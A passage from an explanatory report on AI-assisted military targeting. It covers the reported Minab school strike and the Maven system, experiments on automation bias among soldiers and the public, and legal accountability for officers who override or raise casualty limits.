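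No published finding shows that a commander raised the casualty limit for this strike. The failure was in identifying the target. American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, although the school had opened in 2016 and a wall separated it from the Guard's compound. Planners who relied on that listing would have had no reason to include the children in a casualty estimate, so even a limit of zero might not have prevented the strike.

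The targeting software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines more than 150 kinds of data for military planners and uses AI to help them work through targets. People had entered the wrong label years before it went into Maven with other potential targets. Maven's output included the site among the targets recommended for the first day. The table shows what officials and news organizations have reported about each check.

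| Check | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|
| Database entry | An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database |
| Satellite images | Targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school |
| Preparing the target list | Maven cut much of the work from hours to several minutes |
| Looking for contradictions | Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information |
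| Civilian-harm review | No specialist reviewed the site |

The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report for the age of the images. That age was about 28 times the 90-day limit in the Joint Staff's 2015 standard. The current method is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limit still applied, or whether someone waived it or overlooked the images' date.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in intelligence. The officials did not know why some staff had expected Maven to find such gaps. The staff relied on the software, and the company relied on the government to supply good data, so each could assume that someone else was checking. After the strike, Palantir added a function that rechecks the underlying intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar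 with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function might still have missed the school, because the analyst's note was in a separate system.

Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Their reviews had become routine but were never mandatory, so nobody needed a waiver to skip them, and a log of authorized bypasses would not show when one was skipped. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the error, but the teams' job included mapping the civilian surroundings, and the murals and soccer pitch were visible on commercial satellite images.

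American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours because the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack. In Gaza, too, officers described pressure to attack many targets quickly. But an Israeli officer who approved a strike under the new limit knew that civilians might die and accepted it, whereas the planners who put the Minab school on their target list apparently thought it was a military building.

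### What the inquiries have found

By early March, a preliminary Pentagon review had found that the United States was probably responsible for the school strike. NPR later confirmed that the review had found the US responsible, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Trump at one point blamed Iran without offering evidence, and the government has still not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads that command, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, Shalev reports.

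The fuller account of old data, Maven and missing reviews comes from officials who took part in an unpublished inquiry and spoke anonymously. Their involvement makes the account more than rumor, but outsiders cannot check it against the evidence, and officials describing a "cascade" of small failures may have reason to spread the blame.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was indiscriminate and a war crime, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. It said the US had failed to update its data or confirm that the building was a military target, and had acted recklessly because it was aware of a substantial risk that the site was civilian. The mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos for its report, which also covered Iran's repression of protesters. "Reasonable grounds" is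 a lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the mission cannot bring charges. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the mission's reports, as having "accomplished nothing for human rights".

The mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports center in Lamerd, which it said killed or injured 22 civilians. It criticized this strike over collateral damage, concluding that the weapon, allegedly an American Precision Strike Missile, was too imprecise for that area whatever the intended target was. Central Command denied firing into Lamerd and said the munition looked more like an Iranian cruise missile. The mission, citing weapons experts, replied that video of the strike contradicted this. If the mission is right, planners should have chosen a different weapon or called off the strike. But as long as the US denies the attack, nobody will explain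 what casualty estimate the planners had or who accepted it.

No official public finding identifies who approved the Minab target. Analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally take part in such decisions, so a list of participants would not show who had the authority to stop this strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, so the Pentagon probably knows much more than it has released.

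Officials told Bloomberg that the investigation had been nearly complete for months. In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff they planned to hold the report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. There was still no official explanation of the cause on November 22, when 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) relayed an account from The Atlantic. In March, Hegseth had also barred the military from helping congressional delegations to the region without his personal approval, so members of Congress had fewer chances to question commanders there.

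The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the final investigation report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also calls for its release. The House deadline depends on when the Pentagon considers the investigation finished, and in October a Pentagon official said it was still going on.

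## What experiments and surveys show about overriding and blame

An officer who doubts a machine's identification needs to know how often identifications of that kind are right. That depends on both the software's accuracy and the share of people in view who are fighters.

### When an override is reasonable

Suppose a drone's software scans 1,000 people in a town, 20 of whom are combatants. The software correctly classifies 95 percent of the combatants and 95 percent of the civilians.

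| Label | Combatants | Civilians | Share of these labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Combatant" | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| "Civilian" | 1 | 931 | 99.9% |

Most of the people the software labels as combatants are civilians. The town has 49 civilians for every combatant, so even a small error rate among civilians produces more false "combatant" labels than there are combatants. With no other information, an officer who vetoed every strike on a person labeled "combatant" would be right 72 percent of the time, while one who changed labels from "civilian" to "combatant" would be wrong 931 times out of 932.

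Further evidence can justify either kind of override, but a bypass needs far more of it. The rule for updating is

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

where the strength is how many times more often such evidence turns up for a combatant than for a civilian. A scout who is as accurate as the software, and independent of it, has a strength of 95 ÷ 5 = 19. If the software has labeled a man a combatant and the scout agrees, the odds rise from 19:49 to 361:49, which is an 88 percent chance that both are right. If the software has labeled him a civilian and the scout disagrees, the odds rise from 1:931 to 19:931, or 2 percent. Three independent scouts would have to contradict the software to reach 88 percent.

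These figures depend on the share of fighters in the town. In a trench line where half the people are fighters, 95 percent of "combatant" labels would be right, and a "civilian" label contradicted by one scout's report would have an even chance of being right. Someone therefore has to estimate the share of fighters before anyone can judge how reliable a label is.

The scout also has to be independent, because one who looks at the same blurred image as the software will tend to make the same mistakes. The evidence on how well people allow for such shared errors comes from medicine. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as unrelated to their own information. On average, the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance.

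People can depart from the benchmark in two directions. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its advice despite evidence in its favor.

### Strangers to the task

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found strong automation bias in two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

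| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, from a university | 423, online |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed the identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants in the second experiment ended up less accurate than chance and would have done better by ignoring the robot. Because they were mostly correct on their own, the robot was mostly wrong when it contradicted them at random. A humanlike robot had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

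Participants deferred to the AI less often when they had first identified the target as a civilian rather than an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants took the task seriously and were reluctant to kill even in a simulation.

The task was meant to make people unsure, and they rated their initial confidence at only about 55 percent on average. Those who changed their answers had been less confident than those who kept them. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task as a model of real military procedure. An officer who has watched a truck for an hour has much more evidence to weigh against the software's label, though one who spends 20 seconds on each name may not.

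Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a larger and more varied group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random. People changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations.

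That rate isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates in the robot experiments, because Horowitz and Kahn also counted rounds in which the adviser agreed and people had little reason to switch. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so if nearly all the switches followed a contradiction, people switched in roughly 46 percent of disagreements.

Some of that was harmless, because a person who is guessing loses nothing by adopting another guess. In practice rounds with no time limit, people got only 2.65 out of five aircraft right, barely better than guessing. The estimated chance of switching on an algorithm's advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. A short course could therefore make drone operators more trusting before further training makes them less so.

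### Cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the survey group. When only the rounds with wrong advice were counted, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for other differences.

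Training is a plausible reason, since West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions under pressure, but the comparison cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task in practice, getting 77 percent right against 52 percent for the public. The adjusted estimates account for that gap, but the public also took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot.

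Experience may not help in the same way. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* reviews mixed findings from outside the military. In one study of mammogram reading, less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system. But in a study of aviation, experienced pilots were more likely than novices to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. So a colonel with 20 years of service might do better or worse than a cadet.

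Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. That figure is probably too high. They say they analyzed only advice that contradicted a person's first answer, but their count of 2,108 trials is about what one would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice. If so, a cadet who named the aircraft correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. They acknowledge that the measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

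The paper cites the Vincennes as a real case of aversion and describes its crew as rejecting a correct "civilian airliner" label. The Navy's inquiry found, more narrowly, that the crew had overlooked a correct altitude.

The largest study with military participants, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), these participants were also strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendation reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

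In a 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a researcher describing what appears to be the same study adds that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups and that there was no evidence of automation bias. The researcher also calls it a single study with clear limitations.

This seems to conflict with the accounts of Israeli officers who told +972 Magazine that they had approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each, but both could be accurate. A participant in an experiment has no quota to meet and no standing permission to adopt the machine's list, while the officers described both pressure and permission in the first weeks of the war. If that explains the difference, the orders governing the software's use matter more than any general inclination to trust it. Kahn and colleagues similarly distinguish an operator's own bias from a procedure that directs operators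 to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

A commander who raised a limit would also be asking officers to set aside their caution at high collateral damage. Whether that caution was a mistake depends on how accurate the recommendations were, but the abstract gives no error rate to compare with the benchmark.

People's written comments about machine advice can differ from how they use it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military moral dilemmas, gave participants either a robot or a human adviser. Those with the robot often doubted that it understood right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None described following it blindly. But hardly anyone would describe themselves that way, and people who accepted the robot's suggestion gave their own reasons for agreeing. Participants in the drone simulations who gave way to a robot's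 random advice could also have given reasons of their own.

The aircraft and drone tests also do not cover errors of omission, in which nobody acts because the machine gave no warning. Participants always received advice or had no chance to revise their answer. Omission may be the more dangerous error in a planning room. Before the strike on the school in Minab, some US staff had expected Maven to flag outdated information, and the lack of a warning may have reassured them.

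### Making people stop and think

The prototype from Arkin's laboratory makes an operator acknowledge each prohibition before overriding it. Psychologists call a step like this, which interrupts a quick reaction and prompts analysis, a cognitive forcing function. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which forcing functions reduced overtrust in AI, but the task was planning healthy meals. For life-or-death decisions, Holbrook and colleagues suggest either requiring a period of deliberation before the machine's recommendation appears or showing the recommendation only on request.

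Both versions target people who would otherwise follow the machine, whereas Arkin's screen slows down people who want to override it. Requiring a reason for every override could even increase automation bias, because agreeing with the software would be quicker. A fairer design would require a reason for agreeing as well as for overriding, or have the officer record a judgment before seeing the label. Recording the judgment first would also help keep the officer's evidence independent, which the benchmark requires.

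Explanations are less certain to help. In the Israeli experiments, they encouraged more careful evaluation, but Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which overly simple or demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Explanations can make wrong recommendations more convincing as well as correct ones. The review found that the most effective designs prompt people to check the machine's output independently. For the truck in the village, that might mean showing a second camera angle instead of a written explanation of why the software scored it 0.92.

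Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of medical and other research by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to examine the next one, even if the drone has just flown from a trench line, where most "combatant" labels are right, to a town where most are wrong.

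*Designing Lethal Decisions*, a commentary for the Modern War Institute, goes further, arguing that last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to fix a system's errors because time is short and information incomplete. The robot experiments support this for people who have only a glimpse of the target and no better source of information than the machine. The argument is less convincing when the officer has information the software lacks, such as that a family has just entered the house beside the truck.

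### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame may affect an officer's choice as much as trust does. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that consistently finds people judge harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action with the same outcome. The research did not test military overrides, but it suggests how observers might react to four kinds of error.

| Software's label | Who the person really is | What the officer does | Harm |
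|---|---|---|---|
| Combatant | Civilian | Follows the label and fires | The officer kills a civilian |
| Civilian | Civilian | Overrides the label and fires | The officer kills a civilian |
| Combatant | Combatant | Overrides the label and holds fire | The combatant goes on to kill others |
| Civilian | Combatant | Follows the label and holds fire | The combatant goes on to kill others |

If the general finding carries over, people will blame officers who fire more than officers who hold back, whether or not the officers agreed with the machine. The finding gives no reason to expect different blame for an officer who killed a civilian by overriding a correct machine and one who did so by following a wrong one. An experiment would have to compare those two officers directly to test whether people judge overriding more harshly. Comparing an officer who fired on a wrong label with one who wrongly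 held back would mix the effect of overriding with the effect of firing.

Overriding the machine could still look worse than following it, since the officer who overrode a "civilian" label had a warning and the officer who followed a "combatant" label had none. The benchmark's results for the town support that intuition, because a "civilian" label there is almost always right. But a "combatant" label there is wrong 72 percent of the time, which weakens the second officer's excuse of having had no warning.

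Evidence is mixed on whether people blame machines or themselves for mistakes made while working together. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, cites earlier work suggesting that people tend to blame the machines. Horowitz and Kahn cite an experiment by Chong and colleagues in which people often blamed themselves and kept relying on an AI that performed poorly. An operator who does that will stop overriding the software when that is most needed.

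*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility for civilian harm, proposes that armed forces borrow tools from workplace health and safety to measure how engaged people are in targeting decisions. They would also measure whether people feel overly responsible for technology that is only one part of a complex system. The chapter reports no trial of these measurements, but they could show whether an operator who approves every target feels responsible for any of them.

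The records a system keeps may also affect who is blamed. Arkin's design notifies military lawyers when someone overrides a blocked shot, but not when the weapon fires on a target that the software accepted under a wrong label. An officer worried about an inquiry would then have a reason to prefer mistakes made by the software to mistakes he might make by overriding it.

### What senior officers trust

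In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate future generals and admirals. The officers read about a large war in which the Army used a new AI technology, and rated their trust in the technology. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenario, including the technology's precision, its purpose, how much control people kept, and the number of civilian casualties.

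On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 with moderate precision and 0.70 with maximum precision, a difference of less than half a point on the five-point scale they used. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence or protecting troops than for strikes, more when people kept some control than when it was fully autonomous, and more under international regulation. Those preferences are consistent with keeping a human in the loop for lethal attacks, but Lushenko asked only whether officers trusted the technology and did not ask which rank should approve an engagement.

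Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may sign off on systems they distrust, which he called a serious problem. An officer's signature on a strike or a raised limit is therefore poor evidence that the officer believed the software's estimate.

In the survey, officers judged casualty figures as outcomes, and none could change a limit. The experiments with aircraft and robots also concerned one target at a time, and the volunteers would never have to answer for a death. A test closer to a command-level bypass could use the 20 vehicles parked beside occupied buildings, each with an estimate of eight civilian deaths. Some commanders would approve or refuse each strike, while others would set a limit before seeing the targets. Comparing the total deaths each group accepted would show whether a general order leads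 commanders to permit harm that they would refuse case by case. Another group could be told beforehand that an inquiry would question them about every strike, which would add at least a little of the responsibility missing from the existing experiments.

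## What legal analysis says about who answers for an override

An override that goes wrong can lead to a criminal trial, military discipline or a claim against the state, and each has its own legal test. Most of the law comes from two treaties. Additional Protocol I of 1977 supplements the Geneva Conventions with rules on how armed forces may attack. The Rome Statute of 1998 created the International Criminal Court and defines the war crimes it can try. The United States and Israel have ratified neither treaty, but customary law binds them to many of the same rules, and the court can try their citizens for crimes committed on a member state's territory.

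### The treaty rules

| Provision | What it requires or punishes |
|---|---|
| Protocol, Article 36 | A state that develops or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances |
| Protocol, Article 50 | In case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian |
| Protocol, Article 51 | Bans attacks on civilians, and attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage |
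| Protocol, Article 57 | Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimize civilian harm, and refrain if the expected harm is excessive. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it breaks these rules |
| Protocol, Articles 86 and 87 | Superiors must take feasible steps to prevent and repress breaches by their subordinates, and commanders must report them |
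| Rome Statute, Article 8 | Punishes intentional attacks on civilians, and attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause clearly excessive civilian harm |
| Rome Statute, Article 28 | Makes commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable measures |
| Rome Statute, Article 30 | Requires intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise |

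The Protocol prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause excessive civilian harm. To convict under the Statute, the International Criminal Court must find that the harm was clearly excessive compared with the overall military advantage, and that the attacker knew it would be. The Statute also makes this a crime only in international armed conflicts. A commander can therefore break the law of war without committing a crime that the court can punish.

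Article 57 poses the greatest legal difficulty for a bypass that stays in effect for a period. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides the duty of verification into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object. He argues that the duty attaches to the specific target. A commander may know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object on the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Nobody can complete the verification when activating a weapon that has yet to find its target.

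The proportionality assessment must also come later, because an attacker can weigh civilian harm only after establishing that the target is military. A colonel who raises a drone's limit to ten civilian deaths for two hours has no particular target to verify and no military advantage to weigh against those deaths. Sari reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would have the operator complete the duty before launch. He thinks the duty continues during the flight and that people and machines share the work. His view leaves more room for autonomous weapons, but the treaty still addresses the people who plan or decide on an attack. The colonel would need good reason to believe that the drone or another person will verify each target and weigh the civilian harm before the drone fires.

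### A "civilian" label and an order to fire

Suppose the software labels a man as a civilian, a scout reports that he is a fighter, and a colonel orders the drone to shoot him. If the scout is right, the override corrects an error, because the software's label cannot change anyone's legal status.

If the man was a civilian, a court would look at what the colonel believed and why. For objects, Sari cites the Karadžić appeal, in which the successor court to the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed, on the available information, that the object was making an effective contribution to military action. A court asking a similar question about the man would consider the odds from the town where 20 of 1,000 people are fighters. The chance that he is a fighter would be 2 percent on one scout's word and 88 percent on the word of three independent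 scouts. Asking for more reports would be feasible if the man was walking to market, but perhaps impossible if he was aiming at troops.

The treaty sets no percentage for "doubt". When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that it would apply the presumption of civilian status only where substantial doubt remained after a proper assessment. Even on that reading, a 98 percent chance that the man is a civilian is plainly too much doubt, but whether 12 percent is too much is open to argument.

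Criminal liability is harder to establish. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact, even a careless one, excludes liability if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge. Judges at the International Criminal Court have read Article 30 as requiring virtual certainty about a consequence the accused did not aim to cause. The Yugoslav tribunal accepted recklessness in the Galić case, which concerned attacks on civilians in besieged Sarajevo. A colonel who knew the man was probably a civilian could be guilty under the recklessness test, but a court that required virtual certainty might acquit him.

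The scout could also be liable if he lied. The operator who carried out the order cannot use obedience as a defense if the order was manifestly unlawful, but an order backed by a scout's plausible report would rarely seem manifestly unlawful to someone at a console.

### A "combatant" label and a veto

The law of war permits attacks on combatants but does not require them, so a commander who stops a lawful strike commits no war crime, even if the man she spared kills someone the next day. Her own army might still discipline her for disobeying an order or failing to protect her troops. But if she sees that the man has surrendered, Article 57 requires her to cancel the attack, and she could be liable if she lets it proceed.

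In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow the law better than soldiers do. They object to autonomous weapons because such weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows, whereas a person can choose to spare someone. They treat that choice as part of human dignity, and they find more support for requiring human control in human rights law than in the law of war.

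A strict casualty limit partly answers this objection, because it can stop a weapon well short of what the law permits. But the limit applies equally to every attack above it and makes no room for mercy toward a particular conscript. A bypass removes the limit's restraint, possibly for people whom nobody will look at before the weapon fires.

### A "combatant" label and acceptance

Suppose the software labels the man a combatant, the colonel accepts the label, and the man turns out to be a civilian. In the same town, only 28 percent of "combatant" labels are right. If a scout agreed with the label, the chance that it was right would rise to 88 percent. So if the colonel had an hour to spare and didn't ask a scout to check, he would struggle to show that he had done everything feasible.

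The colonel may still escape conviction because he believed that he was attacking a fighter. His legal position is worst if he knew how often the labels were wrong, which gives an army a perverse incentive not to measure the error rate. But an attacker has a duty to assess reliability, and one who could easily have learned the error rate but didn't has not done everything feasible. Some of the blame may belong to whoever trained him to trust the label or gave him 20 seconds to check it, as officers described happening in Gaza.

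This case probably leaves the largest gap in criminal law, because the officer has made no unusual decision and received no warning. The dead man's family would have to seek accountability from the state.

### An estimate above the limit and a superior's approval

A strike on the truck in the village would cause an estimated three civilian casualties, and the limit is one. A general approves the strike. Whether he broke the law depends on the military advantage of destroying the truck, because the legal test compares expected harm with military advantage, regardless of the limit.

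| Target | Estimate | Within a limit of one? | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher about to fire on a crowded town | 3 | No | Probably proportionate |
| Broken-down military truck with no further use | 1 | Yes | Probably excessive |

If the general lacked the authority to exceed the limit, the strike on the launcher would breach orders and his army could punish him, but the breach would not make the strike a war crime. An officer who destroyed the useless truck could not defend himself by pointing out that the estimate was within the limit. He might be able to use the estimate to show that he followed procedure in good faith, but he still had to judge the military advantage.

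The general could feasibly check how old the imagery is, whether a smaller bomb would work, and whether the truck will move away from the house. If the colonel who requested approval had relabeled the residents as fighters to lower the collateral-damage estimate, the general might not know about the civilians. The colonel would then be more likely to be prosecuted, even though the general approved the strike. The same applies under two-key authorization, because a court would consider separately what each person knew.

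### What a logged warning can prove

In most prosecutions over a strike, the hardest thing to prove is what the accused knew. If a log shows that the screen displayed "three civilian casualties expected" at 2:14 a.m. and that the general acknowledged it at 2:15, he could not plausibly claim that nobody had told him. Under Article 30, knowledge includes awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events, and the log entry is strong evidence that he foresaw the three casualties.

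It is weaker evidence that he knew they would be clearly excessive. The court's official guide to the crimes requires the attacker to have made that value judgment, which judges then assess on the information he had. The log would need to record his reasons and what he knew about the truck. He may also have honestly disbelieved the warning. That would be easier to accept if the last 50 warnings had been false alarms, though such a record would raise the question of why the army kept using the system.

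Logs can also implicate people further up the chain of command. Article 86 covers superiors who had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a breach was coming. In the Čelebići case, the Yugoslav tribunal's appeals judges held that the information only had to be available to the superior, even if the superior never read it. A general who receives a weekly report of unlawful overrides but doesn't open it could therefore fall under this rule.

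A general order gives a prosecutor less evidence than individual approvals do. If an officer approves 20 strikes with an estimate of eight deaths each, the log contains 20 entries showing what she expected. If a colonel instead allows the same strikes by raising the limit to ten deaths per strike beforehand, the log contains one entry and no estimate, even though he has exposed just as many people to harm. An army could correct this by sending him each estimate as the drone produces it and recording whether he let the bypass continue.

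### Along the chain

| Who | What they did | How the law could reach them | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the limit | Set the number for a class of targets | Article 57, if setting it was part of planning attacks; the crime of ordering an unlawful attack | A number alone does not order any attack |
| Programmer | Turned the limit into code or built the bypass | Assisting a war crime | Usually works long before the strike and knows nothing of it |
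| Approving commander | Raised the limit or released the shot | Articles 8 and 57 | Proving knowledge of clearly excessive harm |
| Operator | Carried out the approved attack | Article 8, unless superior orders excuse it | May have seen less than the commander |
| State | Fielded the weapon and employed everyone who used it | Article 91 of the Protocol, on compensation | Victims seldom have a court in which to sue |

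Whoever sets a limit might face more legal risk than the table suggests. Suppose that person knows officers treat a limit of 20 as permission to kill 20 civilians in every strike on a junior fighter, and leaves the order in place. A prosecutor could argue that the order amounted to an instruction to launch disproportionate attacks. To prove that, investigators would need evidence of how officers understood the limit, so testimony like that from Gaza is legally important.

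An ordinary coding error, such as a bad formula written five years before an attack, lacks the intent that a war crime requires, but a programmer who deliberately disabled the hospital check before a known attack could have that intent.

Command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons easily, because Articles 28 and 86 make superiors answer for crimes or breaches by other people. A drone is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime, so its mistake alone gives the commander nothing to prevent or punish under those articles. Shany and Shereshevsky mention a proposal by Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias to develop a form of commander liability for autonomous weapons. Under current law, a colonel who raises a limit answers mainly for his own decision, while his general could answer for failing to stop him if the colonel keeps approving unlawful attacks.

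The state's responsibility is simpler. Article 91 makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, which would include an officer exceeding his authority by bypassing a limit.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that autonomous machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias set out the general problem in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for a machine when they can control it and predict what it will do. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could foresee, so blaming either would be unjust.

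Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could choose badly, and they no longer control its choices. The commander gave orders but did not determine what it attacked. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

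This argument mostly doesn't apply to a bypass for one shot, because two named people have chosen the target. The responsibility gap returns when a colonel raises the limit for two hours. He is clearly responsible for choosing to accept more civilian deaths, but he may have had no way of foreseeing that the drone would mistake a school bus for a launcher. Whether he is responsible for hitting the bus depends on what he knew about the drone's errors.

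Ronald Arkin proposes that people explicitly accept responsibility before a mission, as the user of his prototype did by typing a name. This removes any uncertainty about whom to question. It is also fair to hold people responsible for a risk they understood and agreed to take. But typing a name does not give anyone knowledge of a particular attack, and a criminal court cannot convict a person who lacked the required mental state, even if that person accepted responsibility in advance. Before accepting responsibility for a bypass, the approver should see why the system blocked the attack, the collateral-damage estimate, and how the bypass would add to the danger.

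The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the person closest to the machine would get too much blame. She called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on operators who had limited control over complex automated systems.

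Override logs could make this worse, because they identify the two key holders within minutes, while the person who set a careless limit may not be named anywhere. Iran's inquiry into Flight PS752 had a similar bias toward blaming the missile unit. Elish's point is a reason to ask what the officer who approved an override could see and change before ending the inquiry with whoever signed. It does not excuse an officer who saw an accurate warning and fired anyway.

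Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in 2016 that states pay for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even when no individual acted with criminal intent. She called these violations "war torts", a tort being a civil wrong for which the injured can claim compensation. Her proposal fits the case of the officer who accepted a wrong label, because a victim's family would not have to prove what he was thinking. It would also give the state a financial reason to test its software.

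If a deliberate bypass leads to an unlawful attack, the state is already responsible, so Crootof's proposal would mainly add a practical way to claim compensation. If three people in the house beside the launcher die in a proportionate attack, the law treats their deaths as lawful and gives the family no right to compensation. Crootof extended her proposal in 2022 to civilian harm from lawful acts, which would cover them. Paying the family doesn't brand the general a criminal, and the state has chosen to accept those deaths for its own advantage, so it has reason to pay even if it objects that this penalizes it for obeying the law.

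### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed whether such gaps need new rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that covers particular kinds of weapons. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the convention's expert group, said some participants wanted new rules to close supposed accountability gaps. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss "elements of an instrument", and left open whether the instrument would be binding.

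The fullest draft on human control was the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18 (the initials stand for the group of governmental experts and for lethal autonomous weapons systems). It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Several of its measures bear directly on a bypass:

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | Effect on a command-level bypass |
|---|---|
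| Limit target types, duration, area and number of autonomous engagements | Would restrict a raised limit in much the same way as an expiry time or a cap on strikes |
| Stop the weapon from significantly changing mission parameters without human intervention | The drone could not raise its own casualty limit, but a colonel could |
| Have a human assess the legal obligations | Someone must judge legality, though the draft does not require a fresh judgment for each target |
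| Review modifications that significantly affect the weapon's anticipated effects | Could cover a large increase in the limit |
| Keep weapons under a responsible chain of human command | Supports a named approver, without specifying a rank |

The review of modifications goes further than the Pentagon's directive, which does not list civilian-harm limits among the changes that trigger a new senior review. Another paragraph stated that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, welcomed that sentence in its statement to the meeting, *Box V* (2026). The sentence rules out blaming the machine but does not settle how to divide responsibility among a colonel, an operator and the author of the limit.

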